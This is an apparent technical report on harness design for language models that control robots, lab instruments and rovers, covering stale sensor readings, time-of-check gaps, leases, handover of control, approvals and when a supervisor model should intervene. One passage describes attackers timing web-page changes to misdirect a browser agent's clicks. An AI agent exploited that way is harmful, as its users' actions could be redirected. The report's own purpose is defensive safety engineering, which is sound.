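Raising the models from their default reasoning settings to higher ones increased collisions overall. Collisions during actions fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per run, but collisions during decisions rose from 34.3 to 56.1. Moving from medium to higher effort increased Claude Fable's progress per decision from 1.69 to 1.88 metres, but its response time rose from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds. A slow model can partly compensate by deciding less often. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, responded slowly but took longer moves and had about as many collisions as models that responded much faster.

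### An age limit for each reading

Suppose a quantity changes at most at rate *v*, and a command remains safe as long as the quantity stays within a margin *m* of the reading. After a time *A*, the quantity may have changed by as much as *v* × *A*. The reading is therefore usable only while

*v* × *A* ≤ *m*, or *A* ≤ *m*/*v*.

If a base moves at 0.5 metres per second with a margin of 0.2 metres, a reading can be at most 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 seconds old when the command arrives. During a model turn of 10 seconds, the base travels 5 metres, which is 25 times the margin. To make a 10-second-old reading usable, the base would have to slow to 0.02 metres per second or keep 5 metres clear. Otherwise, something faster than the model has to monitor the distance.

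If a heater warms by at most 0.01 °C per second and the margin is 2 °C, a reading can be up to 200 seconds old when the command arrives. A 10-second turn uses a twentieth of that limit, and a one-minute turn with heavy reasoning also fits within it. The model can therefore adjust the heater safely with the same delay that prevents it from steering the base.

*v* has to be the fastest possible rate of change, which may be much faster than the present one. If a thermostat can switch the heater to full power, which then warms by 0.5 °C per second, the limit falls to 4 seconds. If a person may be walking toward the base at 1.5 metres per second, the gap between them closes at 2 metres per second, and the limit falls to 0.1 seconds.

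The margin must also cover sensor error and braking. A base that slows by 1 metre per second each second needs 0.125 metres to stop from 0.5 metres per second. That leaves 0.075 metres of the original margin, so the reading can be at most 0.15 seconds old.

Some conditions, such as whether a door is open or which mode is active, switch suddenly and so have no maximum rate of change. For these, the harness can estimate the chance of a change. If changes happen at random, once every *T* seconds on average, the chance of at least one change within *A* seconds is 1 − e^(−*A*/*T*). For a door that someone opens every ten minutes on average, this is 1.7% after 10 seconds and 9.5% after a minute. The harness can use this figure as *p*, the chance of a wrong assumption, when deciding whether another check is worth the time.

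### Time of check and time of use

Programmers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. A program checks that a file is safe, but something replaces the file before the program opens it. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) gap. The standard fix is to combine the check and the use into a single *atomic* operation, which nothing can interrupt.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for gaps between checking and acting in language model agents. For example, an agent that finds a free calendar slot and then books it assumes that nobody has taken the slot in the meantime. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, has 66 software tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, and 56 of them could go wrong in this way.

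The researchers tested three measures with GPT-4o, now an old model. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of risky plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls caught 14% of those in the agent's own plans. The third measure fused the two calls into one, with no reasoning by the model in between. Together, the three measures reduced the share of flawed executed runs from 12% to 8% and the average gap from about 1.8 seconds to 0.08 seconds. The shorter gap is the more convincing result, because the drop from 12% to 8% is only about three runs on 66 tasks, and the 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 risky plans.

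Web pages are closer to a device because they change without the agent doing anything. In *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. While an agent was deciding, the page's layout might shift, a value such as a price might change, or a one-time password might expire. All ten agents failed on changed values and expired states, and seven also failed on layout shifts.

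Jiang and colleagues describe this as an opening for attackers, who could time a page change to misdirect the agent's click, but the changes on the real websites weren't attacks. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement can load late and cover the spot the agent was about to click. Most races on a shared device will probably be accidental too, such as when a colleague moves a vial while the model is deciding where to reach.

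The seven agents that failed on layout shifts clicked at screen coordinates, so they hit whatever had moved there. The other three identified the button itself, so the click either reached the right button or failed. This is another reason to name the expected vial in a command to a gripper. Naming the target doesn't help if the button now buys a ticket at the wrong price or the vial now has something else in it.

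The researchers then gave one agent a monitor that recorded page changes during planning and blocked the action if it found any. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the monitor and in none with it, with ten runs of each case. About 0.13 seconds still passed between the monitor's check and the click. A prompt warning the agent about page changes made no measurable difference, because the agent still chose its action from the old page.

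### What does not carry over to hardware

A browser can list the changes to a page since the agent last looked, but there is no such list for a room, where things can change out of the camera's view or between two images. A 0.13-second gap also matters more for a machine, because a base moving at 0.5 metres per second covers 6.5 centimetres in that time, about a third of its 0.2-metre margin.

Combining the check and the action into one step helps less with a physical device than with software. A click is over almost immediately, but a robot arm may move for several seconds, and someone can reach into its path after the check has passed, so the check has to continue during the motion. Software can also lock a file to prevent changes while it works. A lease, which is an exclusive right to command a device, can block other operators, but people can still enter the room and a hot plate can still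 cool.

### Having the new information but not using it

A fresh reading helps only if the model acts on it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios about changes in people's lives. In one, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The second statement doesn't contradict the first, but it should change the answer to a request for a commuting plan. The researchers placed the earlier and later statements in long conversation histories and tested each scenario in three ways, by asking whether the old fact still held, asking a question that wrongly assumed it did, and making a request that depended on the new situation.

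The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. When the new statement concerned the same fact as the old one, such as where the user lived, the model recognised the old fact as outdated 92% of the time if asked directly, but objected only 30% of the time when a question took the old fact for granted. When it had to infer the change from a different fact, as with the broken leg, these figures fell to 69% and 14%.

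A person at a laboratory bench could easily ask a similar question, such as "The tray is empty, so can you move the arm across it?" A model might accept the premise even though its context contains a newer message that a colleague has started a run. STALE did not involve devices, and a labelled sensor reading is easier to interpret than a passing remark about a broken leg, so a current model could do much better at the bench. Still, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a robot memory test with a similar pattern, where the main failure after a change was in replacing outdated information rather than remembering what had happened.

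A model can retrieve the newer information and still answer wrongly. LightMem, a memory system that Chao and colleagues tested, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, but answered 99% of those questions wrongly. The researchers' own prototype checks whether older entries still hold when new information arrives, and marks each one as active, stale or unresolved. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. A harness could do the same with readings by marking the old gripper state as stale as soon as a new one arrives, so that the model doesn't have to choose between them. Notes inherited from an earlier operator need to be checked and marked in the same way.

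### Keeping late commands from doing harm

A model cannot reliably track how long its turn has taken, so the harness should timestamp every reading and give the model the reading's age and maximum usable age. For the base, this might be "distance to wall 1.4 metres, 6 seconds old, usable for 0.4 seconds." *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends also recording where the sensor was, which coordinate frame it used and which calibration applied.

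The harness can give each command an expiry time, equal to the time the sensor captured the reading plus the reading's age limit, and the device's controller can discard any command that arrives later. The limit has to count from capture because a command sent a moment ago may depend on an image that is 40 seconds old. If nearly every command expires, the model is too slow for that level of control.

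A missing reply is a different problem, because the command may still have run. Before repeating a command to dispense a liquid, for example, the harness should check whether the device dispensed the first dose.

Conditional commands handle changes that can't be predicted when a time limit is set. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a browser could accept an action together with a precondition and run it only if the precondition still holds. A gripper could accept "open if the load sensor reads zero." The conditions should cover what the command depends on and little else. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can stop for a harmless advertisement, and a robot that stopped whenever its camera image changed would rarely move.

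Comparing the earlier reading with the current one can also miss a change that has been reversed. If someone opens a lid, swaps the sample and closes the lid again, the sensor reads "closed" both times. A counter that goes up each time the lid opens would show that it had been opened.

For anything that moves quickly, the most useful remedy is a fast local controller that keeps checking during the motion. The model should then send a goal that stays valid after small changes. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* gives the example of "place the cup on the shelf" instead of a fixed set of joint angles. The controller works out the motion from current readings, typically updating it 50 to 1,000 times a second. A separate monitor can detect people and collisions and stop the robot under fixed rules, without waiting for the model.

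The simplest remedy is to stop the device before the model starts planning. When the base is stationary, *v* is zero, so its own motion no longer limits how old the reading may be, although people can still walk up to the device. The harness has to confirm the stop with a motion reading, because a reply to a cancel command doesn't show that the device has stopped. It should then take a new reading for the model to plan from.

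### When stopping is unsafe

Some devices need constant control to stay where they are. A simulated humanoid collapsed when Berman and colleagues sent it no commands. Such a robot can wait safely only if a balance controller keeps running.

Other devices can stop safely only in some places. A wheeled robot can wait on a pavement, but not halfway across a road, where it is in the path of traffic. In RT-Safe, a collision with a vehicle ended the run even if the robot was only waiting for its next command. The model should deliberate before the robot leaves the kerb, and the local controller should be able to finish the crossing without the model.

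A process can continue after the machine controlling it stops. If a chemical reaction produces heat, switching off the coolant pump while waiting for the model's next command could make the reaction overheat. For each situation, the harness needs a holding state, such as standing, hovering or cooling, that the device can enter without the model.

### A plan that takes twenty minutes to arrive

Nobody can shorten the signal delay between Earth and Mars. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover made the first AI-planned drives on another world, with Anthropic's Claude as the planner. The rover covered 210 metres on the first drive and 246 metres on the second, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

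A signal from Earth takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. If an operator on Earth saw a hazard in an image and immediately ordered a stop, the order would arrive about forty minutes after the rover took the image. On its second drive, which lasted two and a half hours, the rover averaged 2.7 centimetres per second. At that speed, it would have travelled another 66 metres before the order arrived.

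The engineers therefore had Claude plan from information that changes slowly. Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It laid out the route in ten-metre segments, then critiqued and revised its plan. Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

The rover handled the fast-changing information itself. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes how the rover compared possible paths "moment to moment" during the second drive. A height map made from data the rover collected on the way shows the ground around it. Claude's waypoints set the general route, and the rover's navigation system steered around obstacles between them.

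Rover drivers also corrected the plan before it left Earth. Ground-level photographs that Claude hadn't seen showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. Sand had permanently trapped an earlier rover, Spirit, in 2009. The orbital view lacked detail, and a newer picture from the same height might not have fixed that.

Two drives whose plans people checked beforehand don't show that an unchecked plan would be safe. In one simulated test by Berman and colleagues, models had to plan every movement of a robot dog from a map, with no camera and no chance to make corrections. Practice helped on a short course, but on a harder one, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed any trials, even after twenty practice runs. When a model can't receive new readings in time, it should send waypoints to a controller that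 can sense the ground, instead of a fixed list of movements.

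## Who holds control and how it passes

On 11 February 1991, an Airbus A310 of the East German airline Interflug was approaching Moscow when air traffic control told the crew to abandon the landing and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around. The crew selected the autopilot's go-around mode. According to France's accident investigator, the Bureau Enquetes-Accidents, the pilot then thought the nose was rising too far and pushed the control column forward. The autopilot was still flying the go-around.

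The column moves the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the tail. The autopilot could also tilt the stabiliser, the much larger surface in front of the elevator. As the pilot pushed the nose down, the autopilot tilted the stabiliser as far as 12 degrees to bring the nose back up.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994) explained why pushing the control column didn't switch the autopilot off. On the closely related A300, a force of about 33 pounds on the column disconnected the autopilot above 1,500 feet. Below that height, in the landing and go-around modes, the same force left the autopilot on and made it move the stabiliser against the pilot's input.

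The Interflug autopilot disconnected once the aircraft had climbed high enough. This left the pilots flying without it, with the stabiliser far out of position and the engines at high power, which also pushed the nose up. The elevator was too weak to overcome both. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and dived three times before the pilots regained control by reducing power. None of the 109 people on board was hurt.

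In 1994, a China Airlines crew got into a similar conflict with the autopilot of an A300 at Nagoya, and 264 people died. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), from Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, lists the lack of any direct warning about the stabiliser among the causes. Airbus had already issued a software change that let pilots disconnect the autopilot above 400 feet by pushing on the column, but classed it as recommended, and the airline hadn't installed it on this aircraft.

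Two controllers with different aims can cancel or amplify each other's actions on a device. A second danger arises when one lets go, because the other is left with any imbalance that built up during the conflict. In Tahiti in 1993, a Boeing 747 pilot held the throttle levers at idle while the automatic throttle pushed them forward. About two seconds before touchdown, one lever slipped out of his hand and its engine went to full thrust. The aircraft ended up in the lagoon. A language model could cause the same kind of release if it pushes a robot arm away from a position that another program is still holding, then lets go.

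### The exchange that pilots learn

Flight instructors and students share an aircraft with two sets of controls, so they pass control with a fixed exchange of words. *positive transfer of controls* (2008) gives the recommended wording. The instructor says, "You have the flight controls." The student answers, "I have the flight controls," and the instructor repeats the first sentence. Both then look to confirm that the right person has the controls.

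If the student didn't hear the offer, the instructor gets no answer and knows to keep flying. When the instructor repeats the offer after the student answers, the student knows the instructor heard. Without this exchange, both pilots might fly at once, or neither might. According to Aviation Safety, corporate and airline operators typically use similar procedures.

The visual check matters because people can say the right words while still keeping their hands on the controls. In AOPA's *You have the flight controls*, an examiner describes a candidate whose hands and feet crept back toward the controls until the examiner could feel his inputs. The candidate never fully let go, and the test went badly for him.

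For a language model taking over a device, the exchange has five steps:

1. **Request.** The harness asks for control of a named device, listing the commands the model needs and how long it needs them.
2. **Grant.** The present controller, or a service that records who has control, agrees and names the new holder.
3. **Acknowledgement.** The harness confirms that it received the grant. Until then, the previous controller stays responsible.
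4. **Confirmation that the previous controller has stopped.** The harness reads the device's motion, its queue of jobs and its active program.
5. **First command.** The model starts from the current readings with a small action whose result it can check.

A pilot can start flying immediately after accepting control, but a model may think for a minute before its first command. The previous controller should therefore put the device in a holding state that doesn't depend on the model before handing over control.

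The record of who has control also has to be in one place. If two programs each keep their own record, both can grant control of the same arm and both grants will look valid.

### Leases

Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot uses a lease to enforce the handover of control. According to Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*, a program holding the lease must keep sending a "keep-alive" signal. If the signal stops for long enough, the robot marks the ownership as stale and another program can acquire the lease. Each command includes a version of the lease, which the robot can check to refuse a late command from a program that no longer has control.

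When a program finishes, it should return the lease so that the next program doesn't have to wait for the timeout. Only the program that acquired the lease should return it. A model that borrowed control from a mission program for a few commands should therefore leave the lease with that program.

According to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, a program that holds the lease must also synchronise its clock with the robot's, maintain a software stop and enable power to the motors before the robot can move.

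Another program can take even an exclusive lease without the holder's agreement. DroneDeploy, whose software can operate Spot, documents an "acquire" function that takes the lease by force if another program has it. This is useful when the other program has crashed, but it could also interrupt a robot halfway through a movement. A harness that loses its lease should tell the model that its control has ended. If harnesses took leases back automatically, two of them could keep seizing the robot from each other.

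### When commands stop arriving

When the operator is a language model, the keep-alive signal shows only that the harness is running, because the harness sends it. The model could be stuck or waiting for a server that will never reply, and the lease would still look healthy.

The harness needs two timers, a short one for its connection to the device and a longer one for the model's turn. Requiring a new command from the model every few seconds would be a poor substitute, because ordinary turns take longer than that. If a base moves at 0.5 metres per second and the short timer is set to 3 seconds, the base can travel 1.5 metres after the connection fails. The longer timer is safe only if the device is holding still or a local controller is checking for obstacles.

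Drone autopilots have a similar rule. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, has an "offboard" mode in which an outside computer sends it a continuous stream of targets. If the stream stops for longer than a set time, the autopilot leaves the mode and takes a preset action, such as holding position or landing. A language model is too slow to produce the stream, so its harness has to repeat the latest target. If the harness repeats it indefinitely, the timeout never triggers, even after the model has stopped responding. The harness should therefore stop repeating a target once the sensor reading it was based on is too old.

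ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, also has a priority rule, called single point of control. While someone operates the robot from its handheld pendant, no other source may start a movement or change who has control. The person beside the machine is the one it could injure, and can see things that a remote operator can't.

The NTSB similarly recommended that the Airbus autopilots disconnect whenever a pilot applies a specified input, regardless of height or mode. The Bureau Enquetes-Accidents wanted pilots to have priority in all circumstances, through disconnection, a clear warning, or both. On a device controlled by a model, the model's lease should end when a person takes hold of the pendant. Adding the person's commands to the model's would recreate the conflict between pilot and autopilot over Moscow.

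### A request to stop

A device's reply to a cancellation request may mean only that it received the request. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* gives the example of a person who interrupts a robot as it grasps a red cup and asks for the blue one. Before sending a conflicting command, the harness has to confirm that the grasp has stopped and that the robot's body is in a suitable holding state. An arm that has stopped with its fingers half around a cup may not be in such a state.

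*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model agent that plans and supervises chemistry experiments. On 24 July 2026, the agent was using RoboChem-Flex, a robot that mixes chemicals, pumps them through a reactor and measures the product. The first experiment failed because the measuring instrument rejected one of its settings. Before the agent could replace its monitoring program, the program submitted the same faulty experiment again.

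The agent asked the robot to stop, and the robot reported that it was "stopping", with one experiment in the queue and none running. In this phase, the robot lets any current experiment finish, and nobody can speed this up. The agent corrected its files but sent nothing new while it waited for the robot to report "ready" with an empty queue. It was right to wait, because if it had treated its own request as proof that the robot had stopped, a corrected experiment could have been queued behind the faulty one.

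The conflicting commands came from a program that the agent had started. When a new model takes over, scripts left running by an earlier session may therefore still be controlling the device. Ending that session doesn't stop them, so the harness has to find and stop them separately, or withdraw the permission they use.

The harness has to wait long enough between position readings to confirm that a movement has stopped. Suppose an arm is moving at 1 millimetre per second and its sensor reports position in steps of 0.5 millimetres. Two readings taken 0.1 seconds apart could easily match while the arm is still moving. The arm needs 0.5 seconds to cover a full step, so the readings should be at least that far apart.

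### Preventing a jump when control changes

A device can jump when control passes from one controller to another, even if only one is in charge at a time. Control engineers prevent this with *bumpless transfer*, which sets the new controller's internal values so that its first output equals the output already reaching the device.

Suppose a person has set a heater by hand to 40% of full power, and an automatic controller is about to take over. Many such controllers calculate their output as

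output = gain × error + integral term.

The error is the target temperature minus the measured temperature. The gain determines how strongly the controller reacts to the present error. The integral term builds up from past errors and supplies the steady power needed to hold a temperature.

With a gain of 2 and an error of 5 degrees, the proportional term contributes 2 × 5 = 10%. For the output to stay at 40%, the integral term must start at 40 − 10 = 30%. If it instead starts at a stored value of 60%, the output becomes 10 + 60 = 70%, and the heater's power jumps by 30 percentage points even though the temperature has not changed.

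A stored value of 60 can arise easily. If the controller keeps adding up errors while the person is in charge, and adds 0.1 percentage points per degree per second, an error of 5 degrees raises the integral term by 0.5 every second. It goes from 30 to 60 in one minute. To prevent this, the waiting controller should keep replacing its integral term with

integral term = actual output − gain × error.

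It is then ready to take over at any moment. The calculation has to use the target that the new controller will follow, because a different target changes the error:

| New target | Gain × error | Integral term that keeps the heater at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the measured temperature | 0 | 40 |
| 5 degrees higher | 10 | 30 |
| 15 degrees higher | 30 | 10 |

If the harness set the integral term to 30 for a target 5 degrees higher, and the model then asked for 15 degrees higher, the output would jump to 60%. A large change in the target should therefore happen gradually after the transfer.

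A language model can cause the same kind of jump with an old target, even though it has no integral term. Suppose an arm's joint is at 90 degrees and its position controller still stores a target of 30 degrees from an earlier job. If the harness switches on that controller, the joint will swing 60 degrees before the model has sent any command. The harness should read the joint's position and set it as the target before switching the controller on.

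Bumpless transfer preserves the current output, even if that output is bad. A heater running at 95% would pass smoothly to its new controller, which would then have almost no power left to add. The Interflug pilots were worse off, because keeping every surface where it was would still have left them with a badly placed stabiliser and an elevator too weak to counteract it. Any handback must therefore also include how much room the new controller has to act.

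### A chemistry robot with nine phases

Möller and colleagues control access to their chemistry robot through a program called RoBridge, which runs on the robot's own computer. The robot is always in one of nine phases, such as "ready", "running" or "awaiting setup". RoBridge checks each request against the current phase before the request can reach the hardware. If RoBridge refuses a request, its reply includes the phase and the action that would change it, so the agent can often recover without help. Only one series of experiments, or *campaign*, can be active at a time, and RoBridge refuses a second one instead of queuing it.

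The agent can't see whether the vial in a particular holder is full, so it has no authority to confirm that it is. It proposes a layout, and a technician compares the proposal with the vials in the machine, corrects it and certifies it with their name and PIN. The technician must certify it at the robot's own computer, in a window that nobody can reach over the network. No chemistry can start without this certification.

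RoBridge lets an operator remotely put the robot on hold for maintenance, using an access key with more authority than the agent's. The hold blocks new work without causing existing runs to fail, and releasing it restores the previous phase. An agent with an ordinary key can't place or release the hold.

RoBridge also rechecks whether the experiment's program is still running each time someone reads the robot's status. The program can stop without raising an error, which would leave the saved status at "running" forever. If the check is inconclusive, RoBridge reports "unknown" and leaves the campaign alone, because ending a running experiment by mistake would be worse than a late diagnosis. It restarts the campaign after most faults, but calls for a person if the same fault occurs twice in a row.

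A program that is still running but stuck is harder to detect. By default, RoBridge reports a run as late only after five times the typical duration. One run in July took 57 minutes. If that were typical, almost five hours would pass before the agent learned of a delay. This high threshold avoids false alarms during a long chemistry campaign, but an agent that controls a device only briefly needs a much shorter limit.

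### One approval for a whole campaign

The agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* has narrower authority. It chooses which samples a chemical analyser should measure and interprets the results. Before it starts, a researcher approves the objective, measurement method, injection volume, permitted samples and maximum number of injections. A separate switch lets the agent begin, and an emergency stop overrides both the approval and the switch. Within these limits, the agent needs no further approval.

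The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them. One was an attempt to measure a sample before the researcher had turned on the switch. Two came while another session was using the analyser. Most of the others were duplicates, such as a request to submit a sample already in the queue. After each refusal, the software gave the agent a reason, and the agent changed its approach.

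Later, the researcher asked the agent to repeat a failed sample while someone was operating the analyser directly through the manufacturer's software. The service on the analyser's computer refused the request. A service like this has to check the analyser itself, because a list of the agents' reservations wouldn't include someone using the manufacturer's software.

The campaign's injection limit could be changed without going through the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written directly into the campaign's record. The change did no harm, because the campaign used exactly 20 injections, but it showed that a limit is secure only if the file that stores it is protected. The emergency stop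 also remains untested, because nobody used it during the campaign.

### Permissions at an X-ray beamline

*Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a control system in testing at the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility in California. A *beamline* there directs X-rays at a sample and has the motors and detectors for an experiment. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, can operate the motors and detectors through the same interface the staff use.

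The model's permissions depend on who has logged in. In a staff member's session, it can set devices and abort a scan, but an ordinary user's session doesn't include those tools. The operator must approve in the chat before the model moves a motor further than a set distance or makes a destructive change, such as aborting and resetting a scan. A harness that copies this rule should allow an ordinary pause or stop without approval.

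An agent running outside Lightfall has to give its name and version when it asks for access. The person at the beamline approves or denies the request, which lapses if they don't answer soon. Approval lasts for the whole session, which is convenient for a day of experiments but much too long for brief control, because the agent would keep its permission for hours after sending its last command.

Pandolfi and colleagues don't count the agent or these checks as part of the safety system. The motor controllers enforce their own limits, and independent hardware guards against radiation. Both block unsafe commands, whether a person or a model sent them. The yes-or-no question is meant to catch mistakes, so the hardware should stay protected even if the answer is careless.

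### Asking a person or checking in code

A person can catch errors that a range check misses. In the July campaign, the agent's instrument request omitted the type of scan, so the default would apply. The operator noticed that the default scan measured hydrogen, but the experiment needed fluorine. No limit would have blocked the default, because it was a permitted value. The agent had also changed the measurement time from 1.64 to 1.6 seconds because an error message listed 1.6 as acceptable. The operator explained that 1.64 was correct and had failed only because the type of scan was wrong.

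However, a person can check only what a confirmation prompt shows. At the beamline, a scientist asked Lightfall's agent to build a control panel and named the motors in ordinary words. The agent matched one name, "LL Z", to the wrong motor without flagging the match as uncertain, and the scientist had to correct it afterwards. If the panel had displayed a prompt to confirm moving "LL Z" by 5 millimetres, a careful operator could have approved it and moved the wrong part. The prompt should therefore include the device's own identifier, its current position and its position after the move.

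Waiting for a person also takes time. During the analyser campaign, the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and interpreting 16 results. If each injection had needed approval, the work would have stopped at the first sample until the researcher returned. Asking for approval more often could also make the reviews less careful, since someone who has approved fifty harmless requests may not read the next one closely.

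Automatic limits work at any hour and take almost no effort per command, but someone has to write them and keep them correct. They can also block good work. For example, RoBridge won't start a campaign until a technician has certified the vials, even if the vials are correct and nobody is in the building to certify them.

Each check should be assigned to the person or program that can obtain the relevant fact. Code can determine whether another program has the lease, whether the queue is empty and whether a move is within range, so the harness should enforce those conditions on every command. Someone in the room may be the only one who knows whether a vial is full or whether the model has the correct arm. That person should confirm these facts once when the model takes control, and again if anyone touches the setup.

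When the model needs to send only a few commands, one approval can cover the whole period of control. The person would see the device's identifier, the permitted commands, the limits on each and the time at which control ends, for example "arm 2, gripper and wrist only, 5 centimetres per move, for 3 minutes." The harness should refuse all other commands and require a new approval to change any of these terms. If the time runs out while the model is still processing, the device should go to its holding state and the model should need a new approval to continue.

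## When a takeover helps and when it does harm

Even with exclusive control of a device, a model can make matters worse by taking over, because the controller it interrupts might have finished the job. Whether to step in depends mainly on what that controller is doing. If it is making progress, a takeover puts a likely success at risk, but if it has stalled, waiting may only use up the remaining time. The controller may also be doing the wrong task, as in the peeler episode, when the policy delivered a knife to the cutting board. Motion readings alone can't reveal that mistake, because a firm grasp looks the same whichever object is held, so the model has to compare the object with the instruction.

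Shen and colleagues turned these judgments into fixed rules in RoboHarness-Zero, the harness from the peeler episode, and measured how many tasks it gained and lost.

### How RoboHarness-Zero decides

The VLA in the main experiment, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, moves the robot in control steps of a twentieth of a second. The harness works as follows:

1. The VLA receives the whole instruction. The model writes a separate plan for itself, divided into substages, so that it knows what progress should look like.
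2. At each 160-step checkpoint, the model does nothing unless something is wrong.
3. The model judges progress only within the current substage. Reaching the drawer, for example, doesn't count as progress on grasping the peeler.
4. Verified progress resets a stall counter. Without it, the harness adds the steps since the last checkpoint. When the counter reaches the *stall window*, which is 120 steps for this VLA, the model reviews the task. One 160-step period without progress is therefore enough.
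5. The model first rewords the instruction, while the VLA keeps control of the motors.
6. The model may command motion only after two verified physical failures on the same substage, or after one of the more serious errors that permit an earlier takeover. Rewording the instruction doesn't reset the count of failures.
7. A takeover may last 1.5 times as long as the skill usually takes, or 500 steps if nobody has measured the skill. It ends early after 150 steps without progress, a drop or an unsafe motion. If the robot is already carrying a securely held object to its destination, the harness can add 50 steps at a time, up to 200.
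8. During a takeover, the model checks the wrist camera before gripping and checks the grasp again after lifting.
9. The model returns control under the same conditions as in the peeler episode, then checks that the VLA is making progress.

Takeover steps count toward the same limit as the VLA's steps, so a long takeover can leave the VLA too few steps to finish.

An earlier version of Shen and colleagues' harness gave the VLA its instructions one step at a time. On a tea-serving task, the harness issued the command to close the cabinet while a mug was still missing from the tray. After this failure, they began giving the VLA the whole instruction from the start, and it completed the same scene by itself.

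The rule about substages also came from a failure. A robot had to put a loaf of bread in a basket and then carry the basket to a counter. The earlier version kept crediting the robot for holding the loaf as it drove through the kitchen, even after the basket was out of view. By the time it reported a problem, at step 832, the robot had put the loaf down on a bare counter. The current version detected at step 320 that the loaf was getting no closer to the basket and reworded the instruction. The loaf was in the basket by step 512.

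The stall window should be longer than the pauses in a normal successful run. To set it for a new VLA, the researchers run that VLA alone on 65 simple tasks, 15 times each, and measure the longest stretch without apparent progress in each successful run. The window is 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those stretches. For Xiaomi-Robotics-1, they instead chose the 120-step window during development. A model that briefly controls an unfamiliar device will rarely have such data, so someone who knows the device should supply the window length.

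### The break-even condition

Suppose a policy succeeds by itself in a share *b* of episodes. Under supervision, it keeps a share *r* of those successes, called *retention*, and the supervisor rescues a share *s* of the failures. The success rate with supervision is then

*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *s*.

Supervision does no net harm if this is at least *b*, which means that rescues must at least equal losses:

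(1 − *b*) × *s* ≥ *b* × (1 − *r*).

Dividing by *b* and rearranging gives

*r* ≥ 1 − ((1 − *b*)/*b*) × *s*.

The table applies this to the VLA in the experiment and to a much stronger one, assuming that the model rescues 43.5% of failures in both cases. The last column assumes the retention that Shen and colleagues measured.

| Policy's own success rate | Retention needed to break even | Success rate at 90.4% retention |
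|---|---|---|
| 57.5% | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| 95% | 97.7% | 88.1% |

The same supervisor would raise the weaker policy's success rate by 13 percentage points and lower the stronger one's by about 7, because a better policy has more successes to lose and fewer failures to rescue. The real rates of rescue and loss would probably differ for a stronger policy, whose few remaining failures might be harder to fix. But even on the simplest tasks, where Xiaomi-Robotics-1 alone succeeded 81.9% of the time, three more lost successes would have erased the gain.

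Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, derived an equivalent condition for software agents. If *p* is the agent's failure rate and *d* = 1 − *r* is the share of successes that intervention disrupts, intervening helps when

*p* > *d*/(*s* + *d*).

At RoboHarness-Zero's rates (*d* = 9.6%, *s* = 43.5%), the threshold is about 18%. If those rates held for other policies, supervision would help policies that fail more often than that and hurt those that fail less often.

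Predicting failure accurately doesn't guarantee that intervening will help. Vasudev and colleagues trained a small model to predict whether an agent would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When the model predicted a failure, their software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a question-answering test, undoing actions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38%, while another agent's stayed at 70.3%. On simulated household tasks, where agents nearly always failed anyway, the largest statistically reliable gain was 2.8 points.

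The researchers recommend running about 50 tasks with and without intervention before deployment to estimate *s* and *d*. This is sensible, but the estimates can be rough. In their household pilot, the agent succeeded about 11% of the time, so each run of 50 tasks had only about five successes from which to estimate disruption.

### Results on 200 paired scenes

Shen and colleagues started both runs of each kitchen scene from the same state, so they could compare the results in pairs. The VLA alone solved 115 scenes, and the VLA combined with GPT-6 Astra solved 141. The combination solved 104 of the 115 scenes that the VLA solved alone and 37 of the 85 that it failed. The 95% confidence interval for the gain of 13 percentage points runs from 6.5 to 19.5 points.

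This table groups the scenes by the strongest intervention the model used:

| Strongest intervention | Gained | Lost | Solved both times | Failed both times | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching only | 10 | 0 | 92 | 2 | 104 |
| Rewording | 12 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 31 |
| Takeover | 15 | 9 | 5 | 36 | 65 |
| Total | 37 | 11 | 104 | 48 | 200 |

The model kept most of the VLA's successes by not taking over. In 92 of the 104 scenes solved both times, the model only watched.

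To see how much of the gain came from the model's decisions, the researchers ran the same scenes through the harness without a language model. This control only reissued the original instruction every 160 steps. It solved 17 of the 85 scenes the VLA had failed but failed 19 of the 115 the VLA had solved, for a total of 113 solved. So 36 outcomes changed even though nothing was judging progress or correcting the robot.

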